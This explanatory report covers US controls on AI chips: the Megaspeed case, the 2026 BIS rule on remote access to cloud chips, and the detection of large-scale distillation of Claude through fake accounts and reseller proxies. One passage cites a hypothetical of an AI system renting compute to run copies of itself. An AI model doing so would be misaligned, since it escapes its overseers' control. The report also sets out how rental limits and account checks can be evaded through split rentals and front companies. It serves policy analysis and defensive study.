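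Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is an order worth $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both amended an existing agreement to supply computing power. Each comes to about $3.45 million per system, which is closer to the price of a full rack than of a single server. If the deposit covered the full price of the machines, Apex was financing hardware that it would officially only rent.

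That would matter because Apex's parent has its headquarters in China, so an exporter would have needed a licence to sell Apex the same chips. A customer that pays for the equipment in advance, and perhaps decides where it goes and who logs in, begins to look like the real buyer. A large deposit is not proof of this, however, because cloud firms often need customers' money to finance construction, and a large tenant may agree to pay early in return for scarce capacity.

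The files have serious limits as evidence. They record commitments, and Reuters could not establish how many of the deals went ahead or whether anyone had obtained the necessary export licences (Vedomosti, 2026). The $13.3 billion total includes loans and deposits, so it is not comparable with the $4.6 billion in imports. The files do not identify the final users or show hardware reaching China. To establish who used the chips, investigators would need the data centres' access logs and payment records, which Megaspeed and its landlords hold.

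Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and says that Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Alibaba is denying the first suspicion, but its statement could be true even if Apex rented a great deal of computing power.

### Who owned Megaspeed

If Megaspeed also had a parent company headquartered in China, the original sales needed a licence even if no chip ever moved. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed has "a web of ultimate beneficial owners" that may have ties to China. Nvidia's spokesperson said Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders.

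Both descriptions could be accurate. Ownership researchers usually start with a company register, identify the shareholders, and look up any that are companies until they reach people. They can find that a company used to have another name, or that its directors also run firms elsewhere. They often have to stop at a shareholder who holds the shares for somebody else under a private agreement. A person with family or business connections in China may lawfully own a Singapore company, and such "ties" do not mean that the parent company is headquartered in China. C4ADS's finding is therefore a strong reason to ask questions, but it does not establish a violation.

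A seller could have asked many of these questions in 2023. Megaspeed's former name could be traced to a Chinese gaming company, and it wanted billions of dollars' worth of equipment despite having no history in data centres. The New York Times found only two employees in its Singapore office on a weekday, although a firm with its machines in other countries may not need many people there. Before the first large order, Nvidia or the server makers could have asked who had paid for the controlling stake and where the money came from. If Megaspeed was honest, a truthful answer would have helped it, and a bank could have confirmed some of that answer.

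### A conflict of interest at the seller

Jensen Huang has admitted an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and who led Megaspeed until August 2025. He testified that he did not report the relationship to Nvidia's board or the government, but that he never gave her sensitive information. US officials suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion. Nobody has publicly shown that Jensen Huang interfered with the vetting of Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company while Alice Huang still ran it, a decision he says he learned of only later.

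The secrecy was a problem for vetting even if he never intervened. If he had disclosed the relationship, the board could have given decisions about Megaspeed to someone else. Instead, Nvidia's staff were assessing a very large customer without knowing that their chief executive had a personal interest in it.

It is also unclear who at Nvidia had the final say. Lawmakers said Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them he was not in charge of it. Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee on national security and export controls, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*. As at Super Micro, directors who can block a sale would probably help more than new executives.

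### Seventeen months between the two bans

Nvidia's no-sell list applied only to Nvidia, and most of Megaspeed's early purchases had come through another supplier. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025, according to the conservative outlet RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). He has also asked whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. The joint statement addressed neither point. An Entity List entry would have warned every seller, but it came 17 months later.

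The first part of the delay is the hardest to explain. In late summer 2025, Singapore police questioned Alice Huang and stopped her from leaving the country. Teter then called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to ask whether his agency was involved, which it was not. In the following weeks, BIS staff had to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval, and were told not to mention Megaspeed in external communications. This account comes from unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in the Hindustan Times article *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. BIS says that it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book", and an Nvidia spokesperson said that Teter did not know of the affair when he called.

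In late 2025 the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work. Bloomberg's sources say BIS already had enough evidence to act. The New York Times reported that people inside the government worried that Commerce's contacts with Nvidia could compromise the investigation. If so, the handover may have protected the case, but it also stopped the agency that could have restricted Megaspeed without a trial. Neither report shows that the contacts with Nvidia caused the handover.

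Prosecutors often have good reason to delay a public sanction, because it can show a suspect what the government knows. Delaying had limited advantage here, since US agents had visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive in June 2025. Commerce also eventually listed the company while the criminal investigation was still open, so the investigation didn't make a listing impossible.

A wider freeze on new listings probably explains more of the delay. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Commerce had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025 and had held off listing Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. The government suspended its rule on the affiliates of listed firms around the same time, which suggests a general reluctance to tighten controls on China rather than special treatment for Megaspeed. But the freeze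 can't explain the four months before October.

Departments disputed who was holding up the decision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said other agencies had favoured listing Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen", as CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal* reports. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an Axios report that Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the listing at the White House, which Commerce denies. Senator Pete Ricketts named the State, Treasury and War departments as supporters of the listing.

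A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury can add a company by majority vote, according to BIS's description of the procedure in the Federal Register (2024). If the three departments that Ricketts named all had a vote, they had a majority. But Commerce chairs the committee, and Bessent's complaint suggests that a majority was of little use until Commerce prepared the case and put it to a vote. Removing a company takes a unanimous vote, which gives officials a legitimate reason to be cautious about adding one.

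Ricketts has proposed a bill that would require a decision within 30 days. A deadline would make it harder for one department to let a proposal lapse. But 30 days is short for an investigation across three countries, and officials who were unsure might reject the proposal. In the meantime, BIS could have sent Nvidia and the main server makers "is informed" letters about Megaspeed. Legal 500's summary of the joint statement mentions no such letters.

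The delay also hurt Singapore's investigation. Authorities there held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they sought American help in tracing server shipments, but two people familiar with the case said Washington's cooperation was limited. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* cites a Bloomberg report that she is now in China, where investigators may find it much harder to question her again. Singapore has brought charges over 917 servers in a case involving other companies.

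### What the listing changed

Besides Megaspeed International, the entry covers Swiftdata, Apex, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand), according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which is much easier to prove than a crime. It now refuses licence applications for these companies by default, with a 30-day grace period for goods already in transit.

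Under the November rule, these companies already needed a licence for new advanced chips, so the listing mainly made a probable refusal nearly certain. McGuire argued that the listing did even less, because BIS had left out a footnote that would have extended it to goods made abroad with US technology, and Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. BIS replied that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is unlawful wherever it was made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely supports BIS, since a separate rule already covers advanced chips worldwide, though the omission could still matter for less powerful chips.

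The listing does not recover or switch off the chips Megaspeed already has, although Stanciuc notes that listed companies struggle to get spare parts and updates. Malaysia's response could have a faster effect. Its trade ministry said it would tell data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies. If operators comply, Megaspeed's machines in Malaysia will need a new owner or a new location, and officials would have to record their serial numbers beforehand to know where each one went.

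## Rented computing power: from customer checks to the US remote-access rule

Megaspeed could lease chips to Alibaba because US rules covered chip sales much more clearly than rentals. Two researchers had proposed identity checks for cloud customers in 2023. The United States adopted a rule on rentals three years later, after a draft regulation and a bill had both stalled. The rule covers a different group of cloud firms from the one the researchers mainly had in mind.

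### A banking model for cloud firms

In 2023 US cloud firms had no duty to verify their customers' identities before renting them AI chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the government require these checks, modelled on the know-your-customer (KYC) rules for banks. Cloud firms would collect information about large customers, look for signs of fraud, keep records, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a firm to refuse a customer. Companies on the Entity List would lose access to computing power above a certain threshold.

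Egan and Heim wanted to define that amount as a total number of operations, because cloud firms already have the figures needed to calculate it. They bill by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour). A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours. Each H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so the total is at most about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The real total would be lower, since chips rarely run at full speed. The government would review the threshold regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

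A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have gone further and prohibited support for remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban, which they thought would lose American firms business and push China to rely on its own technology. They also argued that renting out chips gives the United States more control than exporting them. A cloud firm knows how much computing power each customer uses and can cut off the service at any time, while nobody can recall a chip that has reached China. This argument is good if the cloud firm is honest and US law can easily be enforced against it, but much weaker for a foreign firm that earns most of its revenue from the customers it would have to cut off.

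Egan and Heim acknowledged gaps in their proposal. It covered training models but not the computing needed to run finished ones. Customers could try to stay below the threshold, so cloud firms would have to cooperate to stop them, and in the long run other countries would need similar rules. Egan and Heim also raised the possibility of an AI system trying to rent computing power for itself, for instance to run copies of itself, and suggested checking that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. They presented this as a hypothetical, so it isn't evidence that AI agents could get through such checks.

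### The 2024 draft and the Remote Access Security Act

In January 2024 the Commerce Department published a draft rule along similar lines. US cloud firms would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the training reports. An older order still supported the identity checks, but the rule seems never to have taken effect.

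The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that gives BIS most of its powers, to let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through cloud services. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill. It received some support from both parties but had not become law by 18 November 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

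By that time BIS had issued its own rule under the existing law. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an "interim final" rule, meaning it applies while BIS takes public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited the 2018 law as its authority for skipping the usual advance notice and comment.

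### Who needs a licence

The rule concerns companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or any of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran ("covered companies" below). An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP.

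The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres are linked if they share resources and workloads over a network as a unified whole, even if the connection is only digital, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading one pool of chips over several buildings.

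The rule continues to apply after the chips are delivered. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company to exceed the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, which needs its permission. WilmerHale notes that this applies to whoever has the hardware, including an operator that played no part in importing it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters shipping without a licence must warn their customers about the new duty.

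The most important change for detection is that exporters must now obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks, including whether covered persons directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. The check on control matters because a company can move its headquarters on paper. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS wanted to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the exporter knew of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

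This partly reverses the usual position of sellers, because a data centre's silence is now a red flag. An honest operator also has a practical reason to disclose who owns its customers, because it may not get its next delivery if it doesn't. A dishonest operator can still provide false records.

Holland & Knight notes that the rule also covers some use through third parties. Suppose a Singaporean software company rents chips to train a model for a firm in Shenzhen. The Singaporean company is not a covered company, but its access is partly for one. An exporter with reason to know this would need a licence if the amount exceeded the limit.

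BIS will review applications under the new control case by case, even when a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary rents H200s in large numbers. If the subsidiary tried to buy the chips, it would face a presumption of denial (Federal Register, 2026).

### Existing services, recommender systems and five countries

Data centres that already provided "significant" computing power to covered companies before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or else "face future export restrictions". They must have the licence by then, so a pending application may not be enough. WilmerHale found that the rule does not define "significant" here, though BIS probably means the 12 million limit. It also found that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift, so an operator in Johor with a Chinese tenant has to apply without knowing which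 prohibition it would otherwise violate.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products and content, for example in online shops and on social media. The computing must serve no other purpose, systems that generate new content don't qualify, and someone must file a report with BIS. The exemption makes commercial sense, because a Chinese retailer's shopping suggestions are of little military interest. But it depends on what the chips are computing, which is one of the hardest things for a data centre to verify.

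The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of how the chips will be used, and also covers transfers within each of those countries. When deciding whether to grant a licence, BIS will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report on the parties, the products, their quantity and TPP, the destination and any additional end users. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies. The other law firms' summaries do not mention this.

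An American operator in Malaysia can therefore import chips without the country licence but still needs one to serve covered companies above the limit.

### How many chips make 12 million TPP

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Dividing the limit by this figure gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

So a data centre can provide covered companies with up to 757 H100s, or the same number of H200s, which have the same TPP, without exceeding the limit. National Law Review calculates that the limit equals 334 of the newer B200s, or five full 72-chip racks of them.

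An installation this size would need only 95 servers with eight H100s each. They would cost about $27 million at the price Earthmade allegedly paid, and would draw less than one megawatt, a tenth of the level at which the May 2025 guidance recommends extra scrutiny. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit.

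TPP measures capacity, whereas Egan and Heim proposed measuring the total amount of computing, and the two measures can rank rentals in opposite order. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the limit and uses about 6.1 million chip-hours. If it rents 1,400 for a month, it exceeds the limit but uses only about 1 million, or a sixth as much computing for training a model. However, a capacity limit is easier to check on a given day, and an exporter can compare it with the size of the order. A limit on total computing would require the operator to keep accurate records over many months and show them to the exporter.

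### Whether several customers count together

Suppose a data centre rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies. Neither customer exceeds the limit, but together they have 800 chips, with a TPP of about 12.7 million. The data centre's supplier needs a licence for the next delivery only if BIS counts the two customers together rather than separately.

The law firms' summaries leave unclear whether the limit applies to covered companies' combined access or to each company's access separately. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive at a data centre or group of linked data centres, which suggests a combined total. National Law Review describes the limit as applying to access for "a company", which could support separate counts. A combined total seems the better reading, because the test concerns how much the data centre provides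 to covered companies, not how much any one of them obtains. Morrison Foerster advise the industry to comment on how the rule aggregates capacity. Until BIS clarifies this, an operator with several Chinese tenants would be unwise to count their access separately.

The answer also affects how many customers an operator has to screen. If small tenants can jointly exceed the limit, investigating only the largest ones is not enough.

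### What a cloud firm can observe

| Record | What it can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Registration papers and ownership statement | Who signed the contract | Whether the signer is a front company |
| Payments | Which bank account paid | Who put the money into that account |
| Chips reserved and hours billed | The most computing the customer could have done | What it computed |
| Power use | When the chips were busy | Which model they were training or running |
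| Network traffic | How much data moved, and the addresses at the other end | The content, if encrypted, and anyone behind a relay |

The number of chips reserved is the most reliable of these, because the cloud firm allocates the chips and bills for them. A customer can lie about its owners but would find it hard to use 2,000 chips while paying for 500. An honest operator applying the 12 million limit can therefore count the chips accurately, but it has to establish the customer's identity from documents, and nearly all the opportunity for deception is in that step.

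Operators can sometimes infer what kind of work a customer is doing from the load on the chips. A large training run tends to keep all the chips busy for days or weeks and to move a lot of data among them. A service that answers users' requests usually has quieter hours at night. But training a recommender system can look much like training a language model, so the pattern would not reliably expose misuse of the exemption. The operator could inspect the customer's software, with the customer's consent. It could also require the customer to use only programs that the operator supplies, but large customers often rent whole machines so that they can install their own.

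A tenant's own customers are even harder to see. If the Singaporean software company in the earlier example pays from a Singapore account and its engineers connect from Singapore, every record in the table looks ordinary. Its contract with the customer in Shenzhen would reveal the arrangement, but the data centre is not a party to that contract. The data centre can require the tenant to declare such contracts and can end the service if a declaration proves false. This requirement encourages honest tenants to be careful and lets an operator sue if a false declaration harms it, but it does little to find a tenant that is willing to lie.

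### Divided use

Any threshold gives customers an incentive to stay just below it. Suppose a Chinese company wants 3,000 H100s, about four times the limit, and rents 600 at each of five unconnected data centres in different countries. Each centre provides about 9.5 million TPP, so if none has other covered customers, no supplier needs a licence under the new limit.

A cloud firm can fairly easily detect when a careless customer has split its computing across several accounts at that firm. Five accounts that share a payment source, connect from the same addresses or start work at the same minute probably belong together. If the accounts are at five separate firms, each firm sees only one medium-sized customer and can't compare that account with the other four.

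Five groups of 600 chips in distant data centres are much less useful for a single large training run than one group of 3,000. Chips that train one large model must constantly exchange results, and connections between distant data centres are far slower than those inside one building. Dividing the chips makes little difference for running a finished model, producing training data or trying out many small experiments, because the groups can work independently.

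If the tenant connected the five groups itself, they might count as linked data centres, because digital links are enough under the rule. But the five operators might not know about each other.

The low limit also makes it harder to split an order to avoid needing a licence. A company that wanted 100,000 H100s would have to divide them among 133 unconnected data centres, compared with 14 if the limit were ten times higher. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low, and it is low for ordinary businesses, but a large customer could easily avoid a high one.

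Banks have long dealt with the same problem. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is itself a crime. The law also protects banks that share certain suspicions with one another. Egan and Heim recommended something similar for cloud firms, including official guidance on how they could exchange information without breaching antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

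Shared records could reveal the total. If each of the five data centres had to tell BIS about any covered customer with more than, say, 100 H100s, BIS would see five entries for 600 and could add them up, without the firms seeing one another's customers. But this only works if all five record the same owner. A company that used a different front at each site would appear as five unrelated tenants, perhaps none of them Chinese. To connect them, BIS would need evidence that did not come from the fronts, such as the bank accounts that funded them or the network addresses from which people logged in.

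### Whether earlier rentals were lawful

BIS maintains that some large rentals to Chinese companies have needed a licence since 2023. The headquarters test introduced that year applies to chips exported "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says this phrase always covered shipments to a data centre in a third country if a Chinese company was the direct or indirect buyer, or had remote use of more than half of the centre's computing power. Holland & Knight quote BIS's advice that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure".

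Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", with good reason. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that its export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity over a network, and reaffirmed this in 2014. National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention delivering computing as a service. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that it thought it needed new powers.

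The agency can partly answer this by pointing out that the 2009 and 2014 opinions concerned the service a cloud firm provides, while the 2023 rule concerned the export of the chips. If a supplier shipped 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian centre knowing that one Chinese tenant had paid for them and would use them all, it is reasonable to say the shipment was for that tenant. The argument is weakest when the operator found the tenant a year after delivery, because the exporter could not have known who the tenant would be.

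The older control therefore overlaps only partly with the new one. A Chinese tenant with 600 of a centre's 1,000 H100s has most of the computing power, so on BIS's reading the exporter may need a licence even though the tenant is below the 12 million limit. A tenant with 4,000 of a centre's 10,000 H100s has less than half of the computing power but more than five times the new limit. The customer that divided its chips among five sites would also have to avoid being the main tenant at any of them.

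Companies that relied on the earlier advice must decide whether to disclose past rentals. Disclosing them means admitting to a violation when the rentals may have been legal, but BIS may be less lenient if it later finds rentals that a company did not disclose.

### Privacy, competition and cost

Egan and Heim rightly argue that counting how much computing a customer uses need not reduce the customer's privacy, because the cloud firm already has the figures. But under the November rule, information about customers and their owners also goes to the seller of the servers. An independent auditor could instead examine the records and tell the seller only whether the total exceeds the limit, provided BIS accepts that as sufficient.

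Customer checks take up a larger share of revenue when the customer is small. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, an assumed figure, then a customer renting 758 of them brings in about $1.4 million a month, and a $5,000 investigation is a minor expense. A customer renting eight brings in less than $15,000, so the same investigation would take about a third of a month's revenue. Operators will probably ask small customers a few questions about ownership and reserve thorough checks for large ones. That is sensible, but it lets front companies avoid the thorough checks by renting in small amounts.

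Chinese customers may also move to data centres with Chinese chips, as Egan and Heim feared they would under a complete ban, or return to smuggling. National Law Review suggests there was little reason to divert chips into China while renting them nearby seemed lawful. By the same reasoning, restricting rentals makes diversion more attractive. Nobody has measured either effect yet, and case-by-case licences could reduce both if BIS grants them fairly quickly.

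### Doubts about enforcement

WilmerHale questions whether the 2018 law allows all of this. The law lets BIS control exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, but the new rule comes close to regulating a service that one foreign company provides to another using chips that do not move. BIS addresses this by classifying a change in the chips' use as a transfer. A court might accept that, but an operator that loses valuable Chinese business has a strong reason to challenge it.

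It is also unclear how keen the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is on the rule. BIS, unusually, announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale read this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule at all. BIS will still have to process the licences, decide what counts as sufficient information and investigate violations.

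Most of the operators are abroad, and BIS can't easily fine a company in Johor or inspect its access logs without local help. Its main leverage is over future chip supplies, which works well against a growing cloud firm that needs new chips every year but much less well against one that already has all it wants. Exporters are easier to reach, but they depend on what the data centre tells them. Super Micro's largest suspect customer allegedly supplied false leases and end-use records, and a data centre willing to do that could also supply a false customer list.

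The country licences give BIS a better opportunity, because it can set conditions before the chips leave. BIS already requires a list of remote users for H200 sales to China. It could require the same from a data centre in Malaysia, and make the operator let an auditor compare the list with billing records and login addresses. A false list would then have to match records the operator uses to run its business, which are harder to fake than a certificate.

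The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. According to National Law Review, the new control applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip installed in Virginia has not left the country. A Chinese company that wants 5,000 H100s could therefore try to rent them from an American cloud firm, although sanctions and other laws may exclude particular customers. Egan and Heim mainly wanted to cover American cloud firms, and the 2024 draft would have required those firms to verify their foreign customers.

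## False accounts and resold model access: detecting large-scale distillation

A company that has enough chips still has to train a model, and using a stronger model's answers can make that much cheaper. If the stronger model is closed, the company can't copy its weights, but it can collect the answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Developers distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but they generally forbid customers to build competing models this way. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, also does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A Chinese company that wants millions of Claude's answers therefore has to get them through accounts in other names.

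### What a model's answers can teach

The company sends the stronger model many questions and stores the answers. It then gradually adjusts its own model's weights to make it more likely to give similar answers to those questions. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts, and train its model to earn higher grades. Anthropic says it found both uses.

Distillation does not transfer the stronger model's weights, design or training data, and the model that learns from the answers must already be fairly capable. If the average answer were 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would contain 16 billion tokens of answers. That is too few to replace the general training of a leading model, which uses trillions, but the answers would be a very cheap supply of worked examples in difficult subjects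 such as programming. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, they would cost $240,000, less than Earthmade allegedly paid for one server.

How much the Chinese models gained is uncertain. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says the company's own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese firms had collected, and that better reasoning carried over to subjects the exchanges barely mentioned. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "substantial", but that the company acknowledged it could not measure them precisely. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* notes that some experts doubt distillation alone can explain how fast the Chinese models are improving. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"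 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last.

Anthropic also says that its safeguards against misuse do not transfer to distilled models. This is plausible, because a company collecting useful answers has little reason to collect refusals. That company could still add its own safeguards.

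### The disclosure of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Klein told Fox News that the campaigns lasted weeks to months.

Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a company "with high confidence" by comparing network addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic used the technical data to trace requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic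 released a new model during that campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

The details about staff are the most specific evidence. They could also describe an engineer using Claude privately to write code, but that is hard to believe for thousands of accounts sending millions of requests. The sudden switch to a new model shows that someone was coordinating the traffic, though it may have been a reseller whose customers wanted the latest version. Together, the signs make a good case for coordinated use by these companies. But Anthropic described the evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders have to rely on its reading of them.

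Other American developers made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told a House committee on 12 February that Chinese firms were using third-party routing services and networks of unauthorised resellers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

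The three companies had not replied to Fox News when it published its article. In July, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that its Kimi K3 model's performance came from original architectural changes, not distillation, according to Boursorama's *Selon certaines sources, les restrictions américaines sur les puces électroniques*. Moonshot could have collected Claude's answers even if this explanation of K3's performance is true.

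Some evidence comes from outside the American companies and government. According to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models. This supports the claim that distillation is common, but it does not confirm how many false accounts anyone used, or for which models.

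### The resellers

Most of the false accounts came from intermediaries. Commercial proxy services, which their users call "transfer stations", open accounts in bulk and resell access to people whom the developer would refuse. Anthropic found one service running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation requests mixed among those of unrelated customers. When the developer bans one account, the service switches to another.

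Like a chip distributor, a reseller of this kind hides its customers. Anthropic describes one account that turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had used Claude for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory. Even if Anthropic had correctly identified the account's owner, it would have learned nothing about this customer.

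The September report covers seven Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Xiaomi as well as the three named in February. It attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. It also describes arrangements that are harder to see from the developer's side:

- Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from their own models, and kept copies for training.
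- SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors. The vendors had obtained them from applications and routing services that recorded their users' exchanges with Claude.
- MiniMax allegedly set up its own resale service through a shell company, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Checks on SenseTime's own accounts would have found none of the material it bought, because other people had asked the questions. Anthropic infers that MiniMax ran its resale service to collect exchanges, partly because the service did not sell Chinese models even though MiniMax is a Chinese developer. That is suspicious, but the service may simply have offered what its customers wanted most.

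Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

### Ordinary accounts in an unusual group

A developer can limit how much each account may use, but the campaigns varied greatly in how heavily they used each account. The averages below are calculated from figures in Anthropic's September report.

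| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu, one operation in June | 273 | About 771,000 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, customers' requests passed to Claude | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | Under 6 |

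A programmer running a software agent all day can easily send several hundred requests, so even Zhipu's average would not make one account stand out. The Moonshot accounts averaged six a day, fewer than many casual users send, so a limit low enough to catch them would also stop a large share of honest customers.

Developers therefore check payment and network data for links between accounts. A cloud firm can do the same when one customer splits its computing across several accounts. According to Anthropic, the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and showed identical patterns of use and coordinated timing.

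A provider can also detect a group from its requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of slight variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that somebody is building a training set. This sign was probably weak in the Moonshot relay, where the questions came from real people with their own purposes.

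To see how much the links help, suppose a developer has 1 million honest accounts and 5,000 that belong to one proxy service. All 5,000 send mostly programming requests, and so do 20% of the honest ones. If the developer flagged accounts on that basis alone, it would flag 205,000, of which about 2% are fraudulent.

Now suppose that the 5,000 accounts all pay with cards from one small issuer, which only 1% of honest customers use. If honest customers' choice of card is unrelated to what they ask, 2,000 of them would match on both features, and 5,000 of the 7,000 matching accounts, or 71%, would be fraudulent. If the proxy service also opened all of its accounts within the same two weeks, when only 2% of honest customers joined, 40 honest accounts would match on all three features and more than 99% of the matching accounts would be fraudulent, even though many honest customers have any one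 of these features.

This calculation is weak because it assumes that the features are unrelated among honest customers. A university might give 300 students prepaid cards from that issuer and set them the same programming exercise in the same fortnight. All 300 would match, and a developer that banned every matching account would shut out the whole class. Looking at groups reduces the number of false alarms, but each remaining one can affect many honest users.

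An identity check is one way to separate the students from the proxy service. Anthropic says that its systems can trigger one when they detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail. Checking only these accounts is cheaper and much less of a nuisance than checking everybody. As with checks on cloud customers, though, a genuine identity document identifies the account holder but doesn't show who reads the answers.

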